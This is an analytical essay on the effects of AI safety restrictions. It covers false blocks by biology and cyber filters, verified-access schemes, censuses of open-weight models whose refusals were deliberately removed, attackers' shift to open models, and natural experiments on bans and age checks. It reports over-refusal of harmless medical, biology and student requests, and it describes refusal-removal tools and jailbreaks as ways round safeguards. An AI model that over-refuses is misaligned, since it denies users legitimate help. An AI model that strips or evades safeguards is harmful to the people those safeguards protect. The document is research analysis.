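Later OpenRouter data show Chinese companies doing well but are weak evidence about the suspension's effect. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* attributes more than half of all usage to Chinese open-source developers, up from about 2% in mid-2025. Their growth had nearly tripled OpenRouter's volume since March. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 processed about 570 billion tokens a day, compared with 3 trillion for DeepSeek. By July, developers also had other reasons not to use Fable 5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol at about half the price, and Willison (2026) thought it was clearly in the same class.

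Data from both marketplaces leave out a lot of usage. Tunguz's *Model Release Exhaustion* notes that OpenRouter's rankings exclude requests that go directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A subscriber who left Claude.ai for ChatGPT wouldn't appear in them. But marketplace users can change models easily (on Vercel's, it takes one line of code), so if the suspension had driven many developers away, the shift should have been most visible there.

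Even a clear move to GLM-5.2 wouldn't show that harm increased. A programmer doing ordinary work is no more dangerous on one model than on another. Someone planning a cyberattack also lost little when Fable 5 went offline, because its filters had already limited its performance on such tasks to about that of Opus 4.8, which was still available. The risk is that companies that have been cut off once will later build their products on models that no provider monitors.

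### Repairs and verified access

Anthropic began by improving the biology filter for ordinary users. It consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. The update, announced on 7 August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

Those 150 would be spread unevenly. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology should now rarely be blocked, but the filter still catches requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A drug designer may have noticed no improvement. The update reduced the number of people with a grievance, but the heaviest burden still falls on those who had suffered most from the start.

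Newer models still show a small gap on at least one test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores from November 2026 on a set of agentic research tasks in science. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. These scores can't be compared with the 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, because that was a different test and counted every refusal as a failure.

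Anthropic's answer for professionals is trusted access. On 9 June, the company said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a programme "in the coming weeks". It still hadn't launched one in August, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in September. By November, life scientists could apply to it, and security teams to a parallel Cyber Verification Program. For about five months, most biologists could neither use the leading model for their work nor apply for access. Do and colleagues found that practical help seems to ease the loss of a companion chatbot. This may have a parallel here, since a scheme that opens months after the restriction gives people no help in the meantime.

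Vetting and data retention burden applicants for verification more than the model's price does. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, less than the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5 at launch. But applicants must be vetted, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety. That retention may be unacceptable to a drug company with unpublished compounds or a security firm holding its clients' secrets. Anthropic has planned an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored on the customer's own systems. Until that is available, eligible security customers can keep any existing agreement that Anthropic will store none of their data.

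Vetting also favours people who belong to an institution. Anthropic describes those it admits as vetted *organisations*, which doesn't fit an independent security researcher, a biologist between jobs or a student team practising network defence. Campbell and colleagues found that models often refused such students. Patients have no profession to verify, so false blocks on their medical questions have to be fixed in the filter itself.

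OpenAI's Daybreak scheme for cybersecurity is broadly similar. Both companies continue to supervise users after verifying them, and OpenAI can still suspend a developer's access over suspicious traffic.

Exempting verified users could make the filters harder to improve for everyone else. Scientists and security professionals have been among the best-informed critics of false blocks, because they can explain why a request was harmless. Once a company has verified them, they have much less reason to complain. Hirschman found the same problem on the Nigerian railways. An AI company that exempts its most demanding users would do well to keep testing its public filter on the kinds of harmless requests it used to block for them.

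## Counts of uncensored models and evidence on who uses them

Researchers have found thousands of uncensored models, which are open-weight models whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, on public websites. These counts are good evidence that some developers fail to comply by stripping out safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about whether users comply by staying with systems that have safeguards, because an upload doesn't show who used the model or why.

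### Three censuses

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The company searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

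Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also searched Hugging Face by keyword and found 8,608 repositories, which usually hold one model each. One of his keywords was "roleplay", so his count may include some models tuned to play characters but still refusing as much as before.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models. They started from models already known to be uncensored and trained a neural network to find others by what they were derived from, such as an uncensored model or training data with the refusals removed.

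| Census | Data up to | Models | Compressed or repackaged | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about 4,600 | about 4,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |

The counts left after removing copies are a better guide to how many different uncensored models exist, because a single model can have a dozen copies. These counts are still only roughly comparable, because Sokhansanj relies on file formats to separate out copies, and the remaining 10a Labs count includes 547 blends of several models.

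Lin and colleagues also use a wider definition that counts any model without proper safeguards. This includes some models whose makers never trained them to refuse anything. Nobody removed a safeguard from these, so they aren't evidence of developers rejecting one.

Most of the models are as uncensored as their names suggest. Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models answered 80.0% of the prompts at least in part, and the unmodified ones 19.2%. (10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, citing an earlier version of the paper.) Lin and colleagues found a similar gap using a different set of harmful prompts. Uncensored models answered 69% of them, and models with safeguards answered 23%.

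Sokhansanj's 80% rate includes answers to prompts that were "unsafe" only under Chinese law, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. On prompts that asked for plainly harmful instructions, the rate rose from almost zero to more than 75%, which is a better measure of the effect of removing the refusals.

### How many people use them?

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in his census, although about a tenth of these models had no download figure. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

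Neither number is a count of people. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new machine, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. If the average user downloaded ten times, 43 million downloads would mean about four million users. One download can also serve many people if the person who downloaded the model uses it to run a chatbot for others.

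Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. But seven of their ten most downloaded models are general-purpose releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, and those seven account for 73 million of the downloads. Most reasons to download a free, well-known model have nothing to do with refusals.

The number of copies is a poor guide to how much people use them. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download share is probably too low, because one account had 21.5% of all the downloads he tracked, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Still, many copies seem to have hardly any users, since the 20 most popular of more than 1,300 accounts had 86% of downloads.

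Counts of software built on the models reflect real use a little more closely. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. The average of seven per application suggests that most were personal projects with few users. But an application can be popular even if its code has no stars, and 110 of them mentioned Telegram, a messaging service where people can use a chatbot without ever seeing GitHub.

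Counting running machines avoids some of these problems. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models. A core group of 23,000 computers produced most of the activity. These computers operate outside the safeguards and monitoring that AI providers normally supply. But most of the models on them could be ordinary rather than uncensored, and the scan would miss a laptop that isn't exposed to the internet.

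### What the growth shows

New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to easier distribution. The rise began in mid-2025, as a popular model library matured. The library lets a programmer add a model to an application with a single command, and it appeared in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

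Programmers can end up using an uncensored model for convenience. One uncensored family powered 30% of the applications, mainly because it was the library's default, according to 10a Labs. However, the company doesn't compare the growth of these applications with that of applications built on ordinary models. If both kinds grew equally fast, the growth may only mean that more people were writing AI software.

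Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when somebody released a tool that made removing refusals much easier. Over the next four and a half months, they averaged about 338 a month. The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and producers uploaded about 238 uncensored models. They made 132 of these with the new tool, and the other 106 weren't far above the earlier average. Plotting the uploads against the ban could therefore mislead someone into thinking that angry users had caused the increase.

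What came next is harder to attribute to the tool, which accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If its share was about the same throughout, producers made about 155 models a month without using it, or at least without mentioning it, well above 89. Demand may have risen, but producers also had more and better open-weight models to modify.

Sokhansanj's earlier data fit that second explanation. He found that uncensored releases rose after major new open-weight models came out and slowed in 2025, when fewer notable ones appeared. Producers also seem to choose whichever models are popular. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to their availability.

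All three censuses ended before Anthropic released Fable 5, so they can't show whether its filters had any effect. They use upload dates because Hugging Face shows downloads for the past month and for all time, but not for a chosen month in the past. A researcher who wants to know whether a restriction raised demand therefore has to start saving download figures before the restriction takes effect.

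The researcher would also need to compare the uncensored model's downloads with those of the unmodified version. Suppose downloads of the uncensored model rise from 20,000 to 30,000 in the month after a restriction, while downloads of the unmodified version rise from 200,000 to 240,000. General interest grew by 20%, which would have brought the uncensored model to 24,000. Only the other 6,000 downloads might be a response to the restriction, but they could also come from publicity about it.

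### Why people choose these models

People have several reasons unrelated to refusals to prefer an open-weight model, and these apply to ordinary models as well as uncensored ones. An open-weight model may be cheaper, as GLM-5.2 was in June 2026. Users can keep private documents on their own computers, and no company can withdraw the model once somebody has a copy.

Data from model marketplaces mostly cover people with reasons like these. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Unless that changed a great deal by June 2026, the OpenRouter shares from that month provide almost no evidence about demand for uncensored models.

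Sex seems to be a major attraction of uncensored models. In Lin and colleagues' census, the descriptions of 3,446 models advertised erotic or other explicit roleplay, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Of the 52 web applications in which they could confirm an uncensored model, 37 offered explicit roleplay and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. These counts cover what sellers advertise, which may differ from what customers do, but sellers have good reason to know what customers want.

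Some of these customers want a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. About 71% of the 52 applications also offered ordinary or closed models. One roleplay service had more than 14,000 active users, and its more expensive memberships unlocked models such as GPT-4. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that said they had paid, which is a minimum count of paying users. People who use a service like this may still use safeguarded systems for everything except sexual content.

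Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models advertised for medical advice or anatomy, nearly as many as for hacking. They think developers made models for medicine, coding and security because ordinary models often refuse questions on those subjects. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' descriptions and didn't interview the developers.

In 10a Labs' data, 37% of the GitHub applications were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Developers might have chosen an uncensored model for document work because a refusal halfway through a batch of police reports would stop the whole job, or they might have picked the library's standard option without thinking about refusals.

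The company classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malicious software, as well as the broad category of content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine projects were dedicated generators of malicious software. Lin and colleagues found 229 GitHub applications, had two security professionals review each one, and called 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for explicit roleplay or stories. The two shares can't be compared directly, and neither measures how many users have harmful aims.

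The clearest objection to the authority of AI companies comes from the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals, quoted in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. He complains about the "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable" and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

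As Abiri would expect, better explanations and fewer false blocks wouldn't answer this objection. The developer's case also suggests how lost legitimacy might matter even if few people feel it. One person with strong convictions can build a tool that thousands of others use for privacy, erotic fiction or fraud. A survey of those users might find that hardly any of them cared about the legitimacy of AI companies, even though a belief about legitimacy had helped make the models available to them.

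### How risky is the destination?

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to an ordinary open-weight model still has some protection, because that model is also trained to refuse some requests, but how much varies. One of the five unmodified models Sokhansanj tested answered 39% of his prompts, and the other four each answered 18% or less. Someone who moves to an uncensored model also loses most of that protection.

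Uncensored models may also encourage people who are planning violence. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some models respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. He worries about people who have no one else to talk to. This risk doesn't depend much on how capable the model is, and it could affect someone who left ChatGPT because it refused to write violent fiction.

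A model's ability matters more for tasks that need skill. Open-weight models are usually estimated to be less than a year behind the frontier, but that estimate applies to the best of them, and most uncensored models are far smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's census was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card. The average person who switches therefore probably gives up a lot of ability, although a determined attacker with money can rent computers to run a larger model.

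Open-weight models are already close to closed models on some cybersecurity tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, within about two months of the closed models it was compared with. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting weaknesses. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

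AI companies also lose the ability to monitor people who switch to running models on their own computers. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It could not have done this if the attackers had been running models themselves.

Hugging Face cannot easily withdraw the models. An account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies remained elsewhere. Three accounts had published 52% of all compressed copies, so action against a few large accounts could slow the supply of new copies, but it would do little about files that people already have.

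### Did safeguards displace the attackers?

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the increase extended across sectors. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to AI services.

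This is official evidence of harm involving open models, but not evidence that restrictions caused the harm. The NCSC describes the models as cheap and capable. Martin's report doesn't mention attackers who had first tried a safeguarded model and been refused, and it doesn't separate ordinary open models from uncensored ones.

The illegal resellers are a reason to doubt that refusals were the main cause. If they sell access to a closed model, that model's refusals and filters may well still apply. Buyers may want a lower price or a way to hide their identity. The 832 accounts also show that many attackers were still using Claude despite its safeguards, though Anthropic can't see attackers who had stopped using Claude or never started.

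The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may also choose open models to avoid being monitored, in which case Anthropic's figures understate what these attackers are doing. They would have left because of the monitoring, so a more precise filter or a politer refusal wouldn't bring them back.

An earlier NCSC forecast also suggests that many attackers would have used open models anyway. The agency thought that most groups other than the most capable states were almost certain to use or adapt both commercial and open-source models. Criminals have commercial reasons to use open models. On the underground forums that Lin and colleagues searched, 20 of the 32 relevant listings promoted applications built on uncensored models. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build such applications, for people who wanted an alternative to paid criminal chatbots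 rather than to ChatGPT.

In at least one clear case, a safeguard has pushed someone towards an uncensored model. According to research cited by NPR, a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards so that he could use AI for scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. NPR doesn't report whether he tried it. If he did, that would be displacement, but it would have nothing to do with legitimacy, because he wanted to cheat people and no fair procedure would have made him accept a refusal.

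Restrictions seem to have delayed some criminals until open models gave them another option. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports researchers' view that restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive had kept criminals from adopting AI. By July 2026 those barriers were starting to fall, partly because open-weight models were catching up. If a restriction made criminals wait a year, it prevented harm during that year, even if they eventually found another model.

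The right comparison for the attackers in the NCSC's report is what they could have done on the leading closed models with no safeguards. Those models are better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, so an attacker whom a filter pushed to an open model was probably less dangerous there. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new, and that ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything. But attackers on open models are harder to trace and ban, which offsets some of the benefit.

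## Natural experiments on bans: where blocked users went

When a sudden ban covers one place but not a similar one, researchers can better estimate what users would have done without the restriction, which counts of uncensored models can't show. They measure how behaviour changed in each place, then subtract the change in the place without the ban from the change in the place with it, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a country blocks a chatbot, and searches there for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, rise by 30%. If they also rose by 10% in neighbouring countries without a ban, the ban probably caused only the other 20 percentage points.

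The comparison group removes the effect of anything that happened in both places, such as a holiday or the release of a new model. This works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the ban, so researchers usually check whether their trends matched before it began.

Compliance here means accepting a ban rather than evading it or moving to a service that ignores it. The studies below provide good evidence that users evaded bans or left, a little evidence about harm, and hardly any about whether people thought the bans were legitimate.

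### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, two months after its order against Replika. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public GitHub records to compare about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to release a version of their software, a drop of only 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4% of programmers a day. Broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

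The halving does not appear in the revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used different measures, added Spain and covered over 36,000 programmers. It found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the two working days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them or giving them faulty code. But *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. It is therefore unclear whether the ban reduced output much.

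The evidence of evasion is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than expected, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points higher. These points measure relative search interest, not the percentage of all searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network that are hard for firewalls to detect, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. According to *Beyond Code*, VPN searches returned to their old level once the ban ended.

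None of these figures shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Evasion also distorts the productivity estimates, because it leads researchers to underestimate the harm of losing access. If losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 12% and a quarter of users evade the ban, researchers will measure a drop of only 9%.

Italians could also switch to Claude, Bard or GitHub's coding assistant without breaking any rule, but neither research team measured how many did. Those who used a VPN got the same ChatGPT as before, with the same safeguards and privacy problems. This kind of evasion cancels a ban's benefit but doesn't move users to a less safe model.

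### Blocked countries and unapproved tools at work

OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints. They trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, to detect words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve". They estimate that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere.

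The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot became widely available, so Chinese scientists probably weren't just using a domestic substitute. But the gap doesn't show that blocking ChatGPT made people want it more, because over 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, where many scientists have a strong reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues therefore also compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in the blocked ones. Their data are good evidence that the block failed to keep scientists out, but they can't show how much use the block prevented because there was no sudden change in the rules.

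Evidence about workplaces has the same limitation. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 report headlined "More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work". A tool can be unapproved because the employer banned it or because nobody asked for approval, and a single survey can't show whether a ban raised or lowered its use. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people in Italy may have evaded the ban mostly on their own devices. An employer that bans a chatbot might similarly push its use onto personal phones, where the company can't see what staff paste into it.

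### Hostile communities that left Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two communities to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. The researchers analysed over six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

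Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community. The Trump community also lost about 65% of its daily active users and 30% of its newcomers. These net changes compare each community's activity on Reddit with its activity on the new site, so they exclude anyone who went somewhere else.

Those who remained posted more per person, but they were mostly members who had already been very active before the ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people who used the same name on Reddit and on the new Trump site. These people had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for the whole forum. The typical matched user posted about 43% less after moving.

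But members of the Trump community became more toxic and hostile when they wrote about favourite targets such as Democrats, and they used more "us and them" language. The incel community showed few significant changes. Because posts in the Trump community fell to 45% of their old level, the share of toxic posts would have had to rise to more than 2.2 times its old level (1 divided by 0.45) for the total number of toxic posts to grow. A count of posts is a poor measure of harm, though, if the danger is that a few members become violent.

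Some of the harm may also return to the mainstream platform. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) describes earlier research which found that people active on both the fringe site and the mainstream one brought radical content back. However, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research which found that users who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans used much less hate speech.

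This study had no comparison community, so it could only compare what happened after each move with the trend before it. That is a weakness because activity on the Trump site rose sharply after police killed George Floyd in May 2020, an event unrelated to Reddit.

### Age checks for pornography in the US

Since 2023, twenty-five US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while its main rivals XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws.

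Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that approximates what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, searches for a large site that didn't comply were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

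These percentages can't be added up to give a net effect, because each has a different starting point. A 48% rise at a small site could offset very little of a 51% fall at a large one. Google also judges location by internet address, so it doesn't count a Texan as being in Texas if his VPN gives him a California address.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) solved both problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using a panel of about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners agreed to let a research company track their browsing. The panel records visits even when someone uses a VPN. Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular pornography sites, with 2.29 minutes on sites that never complied and 2.39 minutes on sites that did. The table shows what happened to those 2.39 minutes one to two months after the blocks.

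| Time at sites that complied | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that didn't comply | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

Total time at the 25 sites fell by a net 10%. Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure from the time people still spent at sites that had restricted access, so it includes anyone who passed an age check legally, though they think few people did. The panel also misses private browsing and contains only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children.

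The break-even formula from the theory section asks how many people have to leave before a restriction does more harm than good. As an illustration only, suppose that harm is proportional to time and that each hour at the restricted sites did 10 units of harm before the laws. Hours that continued through a VPN still do 10 units and hours that stopped do none, so the hours that didn't move now average about 7.4. Putting the measured 20.5% (21% after rounding) into the formula as the share that left gives

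0.205 = (10 − 7.4) / (hₐ − 7.4)

which makes hₐ, the harm per hour at the sites people moved to, about 20. The laws would backfire only if those sites were more than twice as harmful as the original ones. The reason is simple: for every hour that moved, another hour stopped. In general, if s is the share that stopped and m the share that moved, and evasion leaves harm unchanged, the alternative has to be more than 1 + s/m times as harmful as the original. If three hours had moved for each one that stopped, it would have needed to be only a third more harmful.

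An AI company could use the same ratio, but it would need to know how many blocked users gave up and how many took the request elsewhere. It couldn't get either number from its own logs.

### Age checks in the UK and Australia

Britain began requiring strong age checks for pornography and some other harmful content in July 2025. The UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports that the number of people using VPN apps each day temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million. This estimate comes from the regulator Ofcom, which used data from the app-tracking firm Apptopia (*Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*). It suggests there were about 750,000 extra daily users at the peak, but doesn't show what they used the VPNs for.

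Many of the people who turned to VPNs may have been adults who didn't want to show a pornography site their face or ID. Freeman-Tayler (2025) of Internet Matters found no evidence that children were turning to VPNs (*New data shows no rise in children's VPN use*). Ofcom also thinks that circumvention by children is low, although it warns that children may not admit to it.

Visits to sites that introduced age checks fell sharply, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Visits to sites without checks stayed broadly stable overall, but 10 of the 17 that Ofcom analysed gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. Ofcom can't say how much of the fall at sites with checks came from people moving to other sites, people stopping, or VPN use that the traffic data missed.

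The sites without checks are a bad comparison group because displaced users end up there. Suppose two sites each have 100 visitors, and a check at the first drives away 40, of whom 20 go to the second. Subtracting the second site's change from the first's gives a loss of 60, when only 20 people have stopped altogether. Brown and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing states.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Five children who visited such sites took part both before and after the new rules. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using only Pornhub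 to trying 25 sites. The rules seem to have deterred some children and led a few others to search through less regulated sites.

In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from having accounts on ten major platforms, but not from messaging services or online games (Bursztyn, Duckworth and Jiménez-Durán, *Why Bans Fail*, 2026). *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), by the same team, found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months, and only about 5% two months later. Teenagers said that two out of three of their peers would have to obey before they would, and they thought that those who obeyed were less popular. This is survey evidence without a comparison country, but a fall to 5% leaves little doubt that most teenagers stayed on the platforms.

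### What makes people move

People move more readily when the alternative is nearly the same. Almost all the displaced pornography viewing went to XVideos and XNXX, which work much like Pornhub, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. The new Trump and incel sites were poorer substitutes for Reddit because they lacked its large audience, which may be why fewer newcomers joined them. Several chatbots can answer a question about a blood test well, but few can replace a companion with a particular personality.

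The effort of switching seems to deter casual users most. Italian interest in VPNs faded within days, which is consistent with people spending an hour finding a way in and then not needing to search again. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans discourage casual users more than professionals. The Reddit users who followed their forum to a new site had also been much more active than average. If AI restrictions work the same way, they will stop people who are idly curious about making a poison more often than people who have decided to make one.

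Strong attachment can lead people to move elsewhere or to stay and evade the rules. Members of the Trump forum were attached to a group that could leave together, but Australian teenagers who left alone would have been cut off from their friends, who were still on Instagram and Snapchat.

When enforcement is uneven, blocked users can move to sites that don't comply. About half of the time spent on the top US pornography sites was already spent on sites that ignored the law. In Britain, the number of top-100 sites with age checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without checks have become more popular and entered the top 100. Users blocked by Character.AI's age checks can likewise move to similar apps as long as those apps don't have checks.

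Regulators might reduce displacement by making unregulated alternatives harder to find. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms, 33% of first-page results led to sites without protections. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on this. Governments could also have phones and computers confirm a user's age to each site. Brown and colleagues think that would reduce evasion through VPNs, but people could still switch to sites that ignore the law.

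Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that platforms should act before a hostile community is large enough to move. Moderators of r/The_Donald built their backup site in 2019, after Reddit had restricted the forum's visibility as a warning, and advertised it to members for months. Advance notice may ease the loss for users of companion chatbots, but it gives a group that intends to carry on elsewhere time to prepare.

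### How far this applies to chatbots

VPNs, the main way around the blocks in the US pornography study, would not help against most AI safeguards, because they hide a user's location and safety classifiers check the content of a request. The nearest equivalent is to reword the question or try a jailbreak, which is less reliable. A smaller share of blocked requests might therefore get through on the same system, leaving more people to either give up or go elsewhere. The pornography data can't be used to estimate how many would do each.

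Most of these bans also removed a whole service, whereas a filter usually blocks one answer, and the user can take only that request elsewhere. This makes displacement easier but smaller than it was for Reddit's users, who had to rebuild a community.

Chatbot users mostly move one at a time. They don't need anyone else to move with them, and they have no pinned post telling them where everyone is going, although companion users in China did share instructions for rebuilding their characters. A lone user is also less likely to end up in a group whose members make one another more extreme, so the Reddit findings on toxicity may not apply to chatbot users.

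For chatbots, too, searches are weaker evidence than visits. Someone who searches for "uncensored AI" may only have read a news story about it, and someone who already has such a model on a laptop won't search.

Few of these studies asked people whether they thought the restriction was legitimate, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they did. In a 2023 poll that Brown and colleagues cite, 83% of registered voters supported a national age-check requirement for pornography sites, yet most viewing at the restricted sites continued. The 17% who didn't support the rule could, in principle, have done nearly all the evading, because about 12% of the devices in the panel accounted for roughly 95% of the viewing time. The poll and the viewing data therefore don't establish that people evade rules they agree with.

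## Surveys and market reactions in which restrictions gained trust

A restriction can also improve people's opinion of the company that imposes it. Large majorities of Americans say in polls that they want tighter limits on AI. In March 2026, Claude's downloads reached a record just after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of its models. Compliance here means choosing or staying with a provider that has safeguards. The surveys measure only attitudes, though the app data show some users leaving. The scandal over the chatbot Grok shows how much harm a company can cause by restricting too little.

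### What people tell pollsters

*Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through the polling firm YouGov in November and December 2025. About 71% of respondents, and 68% of Republicans, said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Asked for their top three ways to ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27% chose slowing development.

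Other polls find far more support for slowing down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Fox News asked voters to choose between care to manage risks and speed to stay ahead of countries like China, so the only thing they gave up by choosing caution was a lead over China. Anthropic's survey had respondents pick three options from a list that included slowing down, liability and independent watchdogs. Someone who wanted slower development could leave it out because they thought lawsuits would work better.

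Support for checks before release is even broader. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Verasight published this less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned from suspension, so one unpopular use of that power hadn't turned the public against it, though most respondents had probably never used the model.

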